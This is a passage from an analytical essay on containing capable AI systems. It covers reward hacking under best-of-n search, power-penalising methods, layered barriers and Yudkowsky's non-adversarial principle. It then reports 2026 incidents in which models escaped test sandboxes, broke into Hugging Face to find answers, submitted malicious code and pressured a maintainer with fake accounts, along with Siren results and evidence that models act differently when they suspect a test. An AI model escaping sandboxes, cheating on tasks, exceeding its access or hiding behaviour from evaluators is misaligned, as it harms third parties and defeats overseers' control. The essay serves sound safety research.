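
#### When more samples make things worse

If the scoring model is imperfect, a larger n can lower the true quality of the chosen answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction once, at a point the paper calls the hacking threshold. If quality rises and then falls, the threshold is the best amount of search, and developers can look for it using examples whose true quality they know. The designers of a contained system may have no such examples for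 the behaviour that worries them most.

An imperfect score does not always cause a decline. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of answer that the search is most likely to pick. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same amount to every answer's score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so extra samples do no harm.

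Robots give a sense of the size of the effect. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested models that turn camera images and instructions into movements:

| Test | Samples | Completed safely | Broke a safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases, perfect scoring | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 cases, imperfect scoring | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
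| Selected human-safety task, imperfect scoring | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Selected obstacle task, imperfect scoring | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |

The researchers chose the last two tasks because they showed the problem clearly. Over all the cases, the November 2026 robot study found that more search with imperfect scoring still improved safety a little, but less than half as much as it would have with perfect scoring. An average like this can hide tasks on which a larger search is plainly more dangerous.

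A safety filter does not remove the problem, because a larger search gives the filter more chances to fail. Suppose one answer in a thousand is unsafe and the filter misses one unsafe answer in a hundred. With 100 samples, the chance that an unsafe answer gets through is about 0.1%. With a million samples, about ten get through on average, and the scoring model may rank one of them highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies this interaction, in which the filter's mistakes determine which unsafe answers are available and the scoring model's mistakes determine whether one is selected.

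Other researchers have tried to keep the benefits of a large n. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers unlike those the scoring model was trained on. In its tests, the performance of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the cautious version kept improving. However, this method can also penalize really original answers, because they are unfamiliar too. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports a method that reduces the decline and draws far fewer samples. Both methods worked on average in the researchers' tests, but neither offers anything like the quantilizer's guarantee for rare harms.

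### Penalising changes in power

The methods above limit how hard a system selects. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead changes what it selects for, by penalising actions that alter what the system could achieve afterwards. Alexander Turner developed the method in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The designers choose some extra goals, which the system does not pursue. For each action a, the system estimates how well it could achieve each goal afterwards, Vᵢ(a), and compares this with doing nothing. Its new score is

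R(a) − λ × average of |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(nothing)|

where R(a) is the original score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. This matters because disabling an off-switch usually increases what a system can achieve, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it.

Here is how the daughter's evening might look with three extra goals, if going to sleep counts as doing nothing. The middle columns give how well she could achieve each goal afterwards, out of 10:

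| Option | Her score | Bake a cake | Swim at eight | Get into the friend's house | Average change | New score if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to sleep | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Read a novel | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.33 | 5.3 |
| Copy the friend's key and watch there | 10 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 4 |

She reads the novel. The penalty applies to the access the key would give her, so nobody had to think of the key and forbid it. She would copy the key anyway if λ were below 1.5, and she would go to sleep if it were above 9. Designers have to find a value in between without knowing all the options, and a system with λ set too high does nothing useful.

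Turner tested AUP in small grid worlds and then in larger ones based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. The extra goals did not have to resemble anything people care about. In the larger worlds, one randomly generated extra goal was enough for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects, with modest overhead. The results are encouraging, but the agents were weak and none was searching for a way round the penalty.

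Some weaknesses are clear from the formula. AUP relies on doing nothing being safe, which it is not for a car on a motorway. The penalty measures only what the system itself could achieve, so a clever system might avoid the penalty by setting up a second system to act for it while keeping its own abilities about the same. AUP also discourages large changes of every kind, because it does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. It would discourage building a new vaccine factory, for example, because the factory would alter what many systems and people can do.

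The system also has to estimate each Vᵢ(a), so the optimiser's curse applies here too, and a faster search is more likely to choose a plan whose effect on the system's power has been underestimated. Designers could apply a quantilizer to the penalised score to limit the damage from such errors to 1/q times the harm of the trusted distribution, but both the penalty and the quantilizer would reduce performance.

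## Several barriers together, and testing them with AI

Designers who cannot make any one barrier reliable can put several in a row, so that a system has to get past all of them. Engineers call this layered defence, or defence in depth. If five independent barriers each fail one time in ten, the chance that all five fail on the same try is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Together they are then as reliable as a single barrier that fails one time in 100,000, and usually much easier to build.

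Suppose the daughter wants to watch her series at the friend's house. She needs a copy of the back-door key, the code for her bicycle lock, the friend's alarm code, the wifi password and the password for the streaming service. On any night she has a one-in-ten chance of getting each. If she had to get all five on the same night, it would take her 100,000 nights on average, or about 274 years. But if she can keep each item once she gets it and then start on the next, each takes ten nights on average, and she has all five after about 50 nights.

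With n barriers that each fail with chance p, the average number of tries is

1/pⁿ if the system must pass them all at once, and n/p if it can keep its progress

Going from five barriers to ten raises the first number from 100,000 to 10 billion, but the second only from 50 to 100.

### When the chances multiply

A search can keep its progress only if that progress is detectable. For example, a login page that displays "wrong name or password" does not reveal which was wrong, so a guesser has to get both right at once.

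Sending the system back to the start after each failure has a limited effect if it remembers what worked and can repeat those steps. It then needs an average of about 140 attempts at single barriers instead of 50. If the barriers also change each time, so that earlier solutions stop working, the average rises to about 111,000. Engineers can arrange this with passwords that expire after one task.

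Detection works even when the system keeps all its progress. Its chance of ever passing all five barriers is the earlier formula for a single barrier raised to the fifth power, where q is again the chance that a failed try gets the system stopped:

(p / (p + (1 − p)q))⁵

| Chance that a failed try gets the system stopped | Chance that it ever passes all five barriers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 65% |
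| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 |

The barriers must also have no flaw in common. If the parents write all five passwords and codes in one notebook, and the daughter has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding it, she has at least that chance of getting past every barrier. This is about a hundred times the chance calculated by multiplication, and adding a sixth password to the same notebook would hardly help.

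A very capable system can make barriers fail together, as a shared flaw does. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system is good enough to get past all five barriers, and that otherwise each barrier independently fails one time in ten. The chance that all five fail is then about 1%. If a system has passed four, the chance that it will pass the fifth is about 99%, because a weaker system would probably not have got that far.

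### Turchin's nuclear plant

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, modelled AI containment on the safety systems of nuclear power plants. A plant's operators do not try to control an unlimited chain reaction. They keep the reaction at a steady level, and most of the safety equipment is there to stop it from running away. Turchin wanted designers to treat an AI's ability to improve itself in the same way. His design has four levels:

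| Level | In a nuclear plant | Around an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reactor physics that dampens a runaway reaction | A design that halts or reports an error when something goes wrong |
| 2 | Detectors and emergency rods | Monitoring, with automatic shutdown at signs of a hidden plan or self-improvement |
| 3 | A concrete containment building | Isolation and narrow output channels |
| 4 | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Ways to stop a system that has already got out |

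The levels act at different stages of an accident and by different means, which makes one fault less likely to defeat them all. In Turchin's example, four layers that each fail one time in ten have a combined failure risk of one in 10,000.

Real plants have not always had such independent layers. Turchin points out that Chernobyl's reactor lacked both the self-limiting physics and the containment building, and that its emergency rods briefly strengthened the reaction they were meant to stop. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

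Turchin relies most on the second level. He wants to catch what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, the moment when an AI begins to work against its owners. An AI cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so the decision may be briefly readable. Turchin thinks it could be readable for as little as a millisecond, so the shutdown would have to be automatic. This method would also require reasoning that people or programs can read. OpenAI now tests its models for readable reasoning, according to 日本時事新聞, because a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not.

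The weakest part of the paper is its calculation of how likely the whole design is to fail. Turchin lists about 30 measures and supposes that each fails 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the measures would all fail at once only 4% of the time. But a system that could get past them one at a time and keep its progress would need only about 33 tries. Even if the 4% is right, there is about an even chance that at least one of 16 systems contained this way would escape.

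Turchin acknowledges part of this problem. He notes that Yudkowsky has objected to multiplying many small probabilities, and suggests this is because a capable enough agent may get through every stage or find a way around them. He therefore expects the design to work only for AI at around human level. His intuitive guess is that a system equal to ten people working together could be safe, while one equal to more than a thousand could break most of the defences.

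He also wants people to use such a system rarely. If each question carries a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster, there is a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 questions safely. A billion questions at the same risk would cause an average of 100,000 disasters. This advice suits a laboratory with a few important questions, but not a company that sells answers to everyone.

### Defenders can search too

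The people who maintain a barrier can use fast search to look for its flaws. In August 2025, DARPA finished a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

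In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to let companies and open-source projects use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. By early June, about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026).

Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software, and the security company VulnCheck has been checking it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives these figures:

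| Anthropic's ledger | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In those eight weeks the ledger gained about 215 findings a day and roughly one fix every four days.

These figures make the repair work look worse than it is. Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches, and VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to the company, twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. But even if the true number of repairs were ten times the ledger's count, it would still be a small fraction of the findings.

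One reason is that somebody has to check each report. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 34 of the reports that Anthropic later published. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Those reports came from a newer scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so they may be worse than average. Even so, the maintainers' results are hard to reconcile with the statement in the ledger that 94.2% of its findings are real.

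AI can also write repairs, with mixed results. About half the AI-written repairs in a study that Keith Hoodlet co-wrote did not work, according to the title of a podcast episode by Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. The planted flaws in DARPA's competition seem to have been easier to repair. Even a successful repair can take longer than the search. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had an AI agent check his personal website. The agent found 13 security problems in about 15 minutes and spent another hour addressing them.

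Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also regard repair as the main bottleneck. Containment therefore depends more on how quickly defenders can fix flaws than on how quickly they find them.

#### Testing containment with the strongest models

OpenAI tests its own barriers the same way. It says teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the containment around its research, by reaching the internet or crossing other boundaries. After the incidents of July and September 2026, it tightened this containment and put new blocks in two independent layers.

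OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the tests found escapes from virtual machines that engineers had already hardened, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. The company resumed frontier training with stronger defences. It is far better to learn of such flaws from a test than from an accident, but the results also show that the earlier hardening deserved little confidence.

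Estimating how many flaws the tests missed is harder. Suppose two teams test a barrier independently. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so a reasonable guess is that it found half of all the flaws. That would make 100 in total, 30 of which neither team found. However, two teams of similar models will tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low. Using models from different developers, or people as well as models, would make the comparison more informative.

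Two further problems are specific to AI testers. The strongest existing model can test the barrier for its successor, but the successor may find flaws that the older model could not. A tester might also conceal a flaw it finds. Drexler's advice to use systems with different histories and opposed objectives helps with concealment, since one honest tester is enough to reveal a flaw that the others hide.

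#### Who has the advantage

The system needs only one usable gap, so the defenders have to close them all. If a barrier has 100 usable gaps and the defenders close each with 99% probability, they have only a 37% chance of closing every one. If the system then has a one-in-ten chance of finding each remaining gap, its overall chance of finding at least one is about 10%. If the defenders first remove features until the barrier has only 50 usable gaps, that chance falls to about 5%.

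Defenders control the design, so they can remove features. They also move first, and they can read source code that the system may never see, though this last advantage disappears when the software is public. Searching for gaps helps only if they close the ones they find, and it helps most when they search with the same model they expect to contain, because it will tend to find the gaps that the contained copy would find.

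Glasswing's repairs are slow partly because the flaws are in other people's software. A flaw in a public code library may need a volunteer to repair it and millions of users to install the new version. A developer's own barrier, by contrast, runs in a limited number of data centres, and the developer can postpone a training run until the repair is finished. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days while it investigated the September incident. But a pause sets a company back against its competitors, so this advantage helps only a developer willing to accept the delay.

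### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue broadly for limiting AI's power instead of its capability. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to spread. They consider it impractical to stop capable AI from spreading, and want people to focus on keeping capable systems from gaining power.

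Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people owe most of their power to technology, since human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, and that people with AI tools will therefore be much harder to overpower than people without them. Their essay recommends familiar methods from engineering and computer security, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it behaves abnormally, and the rule of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires. They also want society to become more resilient, so that it can recover from failures.

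If they are right, premise 5 of the original argument will usually fail, because a system that finds a way round a restriction will lack the power to use it. They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That would weaken the version of the prisoner story in which the prisoner talks a guard into opening the door. It would not help Alice much, because she believes the dangerous blueprint she follows is in everyone's interest.

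*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the slow timetable that the essay relies on. It points out that people already use AI at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. If AI spreads this quickly, there will be less time to find out which controls work.

A more basic difficulty is that people voluntarily give AI systems power, as OpenAI does with its own models. 日本時事新聞 reports that during research the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. When staff start using a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. The company tests the model before allowing this access,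 then relies more on alignment, monitoring and filters that block dangerous actions.

Least privilege is not enough on its own, because a more capable system can do jobs that require more access. An AI that repairs a company's servers, for example, needs permission to change them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that companies should leave such jobs to people or divide them into parts that need less access. This is sound advice, but a company that follows it loses some of the benefit of using a more capable system, and its competitors may not follow it.

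The two camps disagree less than the titles suggest. Later in 2025, members of both published a list of points they agreed on. They accepted that very strong general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that for now AI should not control critical systems.

### The climber who needs chalk

Some philosophers think that partial safety could be worse than none. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, whose subtitle is *A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. If you give it to her, she will climb higher before she falls, so you should refuse. They argue that safety measures for AI may have the same effect:

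1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Layered barriers seem to fit this argument well, since their purpose is to make a breach take longer. Suppose the harm from a failure grows by 5% a year, and barriers cut the system's chance of failing in any year from 50% to 10%. The first failure is then on average about 1.7 times as harmful with barriers as without them.

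But the same barriers prevent four-fifths of the failures. If people recover from each failure and carry on, the total expected harm over any fixed period is also four-fifths lower. Cappelen and colleagues accept that looking only at the first failure can mislead. Their example is a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is still the right thing to do if the other attacks will happen anyway. They reply that an early disaster might make later ones less likely, for instance by prompting better precautions. This is possible, but it is an uncomfortable reason to allow an early disaster.

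The first premise is also open to doubt. If the chance of failure starts at 10% a year and halves every year, there is about an 81% chance that no failure ever happens. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving indefinitely, because every measure depends on fallible people and equipment. If those weaknesses keep the yearly risk from falling below one in 1,000, failure is certain eventually, but at that rate it takes about a thousand years on average. A lot could change by then, and the system might no longer be in use.

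The second premise fails if a restriction also limits the damage. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, because a falling climber can grab them. Similarly, a barrier that keeps a system away from bank accounts or laboratory equipment leaves it with less power when another barrier fails. They doubt such measures can keep up with AI whose potential for harm grows without limit. That objection is fair if developers also keep giving the system more access.

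Their argument is most convincing in that situation. Turchin similarly warns that a good containment system may encourage its owners to run more dangerous experiments, much as a helmet may encourage a cyclist to go faster. Anthropic has already given Claude more access as its safeguards have improved. Any assessment of whether a new barrier reduces the risk would have to include the extra access that developers grant because of it.

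Cappelen and colleagues also discuss the hope that people will learn from a serious failure. Tests are a safer way to learn, because an AI agent that escapes a test environment can reveal a flaw without having the power to do much harm. This only works if there is a second barrier around the test environment and engineers repair the flaw before they give the next model more to do.

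## Systems that do not look for a way out

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks designers should ask why a system would look for a way out before they ask whether it would find one. His non-adversarial principle holds that an AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with the people who operate it. The page *Non-adversarial principle* on Arbital, a website that hosted much of his work on AI alignment, gives the example of a designer who does not want an AI to use the internet.

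An operator may first think of disconnecting the computer. If the AI would misuse a connection, she is then relying on its search for one to fail. That works only if she has closed every route, including those she never imagined, and she could hardly be confident of that even if it were true. Examples do not help much, because people can list only the escape routes they have already thought of.

Yudkowsky would rather the system not search for a way out at all. Its designers set in motion everything that happens inside the computer, so if part of the program is looking for ways to outwit them, they have already made a mistake, even if it finds nothing. Arbital compares such a design to a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

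The designer should still disconnect the computer, but only as a fallback. Engineers put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts, though they don't expect it to melt. Under this principle, an escape attempt by the AI means the design has failed, even if the barrier stops the attempt. The designers should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

The principle matters for fast searches because it aims at a quantity that speed does not directly increase. Let r be the share of tasks on which a system looks for a way out, and b the chance that it finds and uses one when it looks. The chance of a breach on any one task is then

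r × b ≤ r

Barriers lower b and faster search raises it, but b can never exceed 1. If r is one in a million, meaning the system looks for a way out on one task in a million, the chance of a breach is at most one in a million per task, however fast the system searches. This is a much better guarantee than most barriers provide, as long as r is that low and stays low as the system improves.

### Directing, limiting and opposing

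Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* separates three ways of preventing a bad outcome. They differ in what would happen if the AI suddenly got an internet connection, or if the parents forgot to switch off the router:

| Approach | The AI with a connection | The daughter with the router on |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Uses it well, because it wants good outcomes and knows which actions lead to them | Goes to bed, because she wants to be awake at school |
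| Limiting | Does nothing with it, because nobody has approved the internet as something for it to think about or act on | Reads her book and never considers what else she could do |
| Opposing | Misuses it, because only the missing connection was stopping it | Watches her series |

Yudkowsky wants designers to rely on directing and limiting, and to plan as if every opposing measure had failed. A related check is to imagine that the AI suddenly became all-powerful and all-knowing. If the result would be a disaster, only the AI's lack of power is preventing one.

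Directing is harder than limiting. A designer who could reliably make an AI want the right things would have little need for containment. Limiting means having an allowlist for thoughts as well as actions, but an AI that is good at explaining the world will tend to discover things its designers left off the list. For example, if people sometimes press a shutdown button, the best explanation of why the computer stops will include the button.

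#### Useful searches contain unwanted ones

The main difficulty is that a system searching for ways to reach a goal also searches for ways round anything that blocks it. If the daughter has promised a friend that she will finish the series by Saturday, she will think about ways round the router even if she has no particular wish to defy her parents. Similarly, Russell's coffee robot might disable its off-switch just to finish its errand.

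Designers can try to remove the search for a way out, but it tends to come back in another form, as the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital describes several attempts to fix this in a robot that fetches coffee. If designers give the robot the goal of having an off-switch, it keeps the switch but tries to stop people from pressing it. If its goal is for the switch to be pressed whenever people want that, it tries to influence what they want. If its goal is to shut down once someone presses the switch, it may first build another machine to fetch the coffee. How to build a system that does not look for a way out is still a major open problem.

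This also means that r can rise with capability. A system asked to make coffee will find only plans that involve the kettle, unless it searches widely enough to find plans that also involve disabling its off-switch. A system that never looked for a way out in testing might therefore start looking for one when its developers give it more computing power or a harder task.

Taken literally, the principle is too strict, because it would forbid even searches for ways to do harm that help the designers. OpenAI, for example, continually has its strongest models attack the company's own containment so that engineers can repair the flaws, which works as long as the models report what they find.

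### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, most of this debate relied on imagined systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The models then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

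*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts how the agents had been looking for a way onto the internet since about April and found one in late May. They divided the work among themselves. Rather than solve a cybersecurity test honestly, they broke into Hugging Face, which they reasoned might hold the answers. By 19 July they also had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters.

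This case fits the original argument closely, since the system searched, found an option the engineers had not covered, and took it. It also fits Yudkowsky's account of where such searches come from, because the agents had a task and thought the answers were on the other side of the barrier. Anthropic described a similar tendency in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own, but had seen it willing to misbehave to complete difficult tasks.

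OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, where it found a different kind of failure. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

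In its July test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access, which was its normal practice for such tests at the time but has since stopped. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

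News reports often call all of these escapes, but a model got past a barrier to the internet in only one of the cases below:

| Case | Barrier to the internet | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed in July | In place, but the models got past it | Models entered Hugging Face's systems |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Missing by mistake | Claude entered the systems of outside organisations |
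| UK AI Security Institute's test | Left out on purpose | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs |
| Tests inside Anthropic's own sandbox | In place, and it held | Models made use of configuration mistakes but compromised nothing outside |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which describes an automated search of recent tests of unreleased models. Anthropic has also added a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

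The cases without a barrier show what a model did when nothing blocked it, so they are evidence about premise 5 but not about whether a fast search can defeat a barrier.

However, they do not give a reliable rate. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, quotes Anthropic's first count of three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. The rate in the institute's test was 21%, almost 5,000 times as high. Anthropic's total covers runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, so in most of them Claude may have had no connection or no reason to use one. The institute tested one very capable model on a hard task with the connection open throughout. Neither test used the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models.

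Anthropic judged Claude's actions in its four incidents misaligned but narrow. The models never stopped trying to solve the exercise, and sometimes tried to end the task. They did not coordinate with other agents or hide what they had done. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack a computer. This assessment is reasonable but incomplete, because OpenAI's agents did coordinate and many ordinary tasks involve obstacles.

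#### When the model learned that the target was real

A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated has made a mistake that better information might correct. Some evidence supports this explanation. Forkast reports that in one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 described an action in its reasoning as "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", then persuaded itself that its surroundings were simulated.

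But when Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed the situation from its July test and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The attack rate did not fall. When the institute asked about such an attack separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

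So the model could recognise the harm and still cause it. This weakens any plan that relies on the good judgement a model shows when people ask it questions. However, the institute only told the model a fact about the target and did not order it to leave the target alone. The model may also have doubted what it was told. In the same replay, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

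### Siren

Anthropic built an evaluation called Siren to find out how often models leave a sandbox when they can, and what they do next. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something just outside the sandbox, such as a file or a password, would help the model finish the task.

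The test uses 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same situations. The instructions never give the model permission to leave. Many scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the cost of failure. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) lists six models that took the test without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. The whole test runs inside a second, stronger sandbox to prevent accidents like those of the summer.

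The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but rarely misused what they found. Siren defines "misaligned use" as using outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. The newest models did this in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

#### Three different rates

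Anthropic also reported figures of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These seem to conflict with Siren's figures because, as Faisal explains, they come from a separate evaluation, which counted how often a model used outside material across more than 1,800 scenarios.

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, helps to make sense of the numbers by distinguishing three things a model might do. It can reach outside the sandbox, use something it finds there, or use it without any reasonable authorisation. Each of these is a narrower category than the one before:

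| What the model did | Evaluation | Newest models | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used outside material | Separate evaluation | 3.1% to 5.1% | 39% |
| Used it without reasonable authorisation | Siren | 0.6% to 1.6% | 25.8% |

The newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, so the figures are in the expected order. But the two evaluations used different scenarios, so subtracting one rate from another would be misleading. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes a WIRED report that the newest models "fell for the honeypot" in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases. Those figures are the rate of misuse, but a reader could easily mistake them for the rate of leaving the sandbox, which is at least 13 times higher.

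The drop from 25.8% to between 0.6% and 1.6% is a 16- to 43-fold reduction within one family of models. Oscar O'Rahilly, one of Siren's developers, told WIRED that Anthropic had added examples of this kind to the models' training, and that this "could be a driving factor". He also thought smarter models might do better because they reason about whether to give in to the temptation. Anthropic has not fully established the cause.

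These results count against the simplest version of the claim about fast searches, that more capable models are always more likely to take an option the limits don't cover, because Mythos 5.2 did no worse than Mythos 5. But the remaining rates are too high to rely on the models' restraint alone, because small risks add up over many tasks. Real tasks should be less tempting than Siren's, since the researchers designed those scenarios to be hard to resist.

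#### What simple instructions changed

The easiest measure was to tell each model what type of sandbox it was in and give it six rules, including "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". Each model then reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

Faisal also reports what happened when the researchers changed other parts of the set-up. The differences in the first three rows are in percentage points:

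| Change | How often models reached outside |
|---|---|
| Removing deadlines and warnings about cost | Changed by at most 6 points |
| Removing instructions that put the model in charge of its computer, or asked for an exhaustive search and an account of it | Fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models |
| Giving the model a tool for reporting weaknesses | Fell by 7 to 33 points |
| Combining the rules, the reporting tool and a check on each action | Fell to between 0% and 3.7% of scenarios |

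The second row nearly demonstrates Yudkowsky's difficulty. Developers often have good reason to ask an agent for a thorough search and to give it control of its machine. In Siren, instructions of this kind made the model much more likely to search places it should not have. Pressure such as deadlines had far less effect, although an observer might have expected it to matter most.

The reporting tool, like the parents' offer of two episodes on Saturday, adds an acceptable option. Without it, a model that notices a weakness can only exploit the weakness or give up on the task. The rule about stopping is much better than a ban on particular routes because it applies to anything the task needs that the model does not have, so nobody has to list the ways of getting it. But it is still a written rule that depends on the model's cooperation.

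With all the measures in place, misaligned use of outside material fell to zero in five models. In Mythos 5, it fell from more than a quarter of scenarios to 0.1%, without retraining. That suggests much of the original behaviour came from unclear instructions and few good alternatives, and little from a determination to get out. However, the third measure, auto mode, checks each action before it runs, so some of the improvement may come from blocking the model's actions.

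Faisal concludes that clear rules are more effective than any barrier. Siren can't show this, because its designers weakened the barriers before the test. Anthropic says that the measures do not replace proper configuration and repairs, and that the rates do not predict how often models leave sandboxes in real use.

A rate of zero in testing also does not mean that the real rate is zero. If the 1,700 scenarios were a random sample of the temptations a model will face, finding no misuse in them would still be consistent with a true rate of about one in 570. At that rate, a million such temptations would lead to about 1,750 cases of misuse.

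### Models that suspect a test

Tests like Siren are useful only if a model behaves in much the same way outside them. Models now often suspect that they are being tested, and they do not always write this down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos Preview and found such unwritten suspicions in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests.

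Later models appear to act on their suspicions more often. Anthropic had an investigator examine the internal workings of its models during automated audits, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the shares of transcripts that reached this score:

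| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so the two percentages are compatible.

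cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic published almost nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. Some idea of the possible size is easy to calculate. Let m be the misuse rate in a test and w the share of runs in which the model behaves perfectly only because it suspects a test. If it would otherwise behave as it does in the remaining runs, the true rate is

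m / (1 − w)

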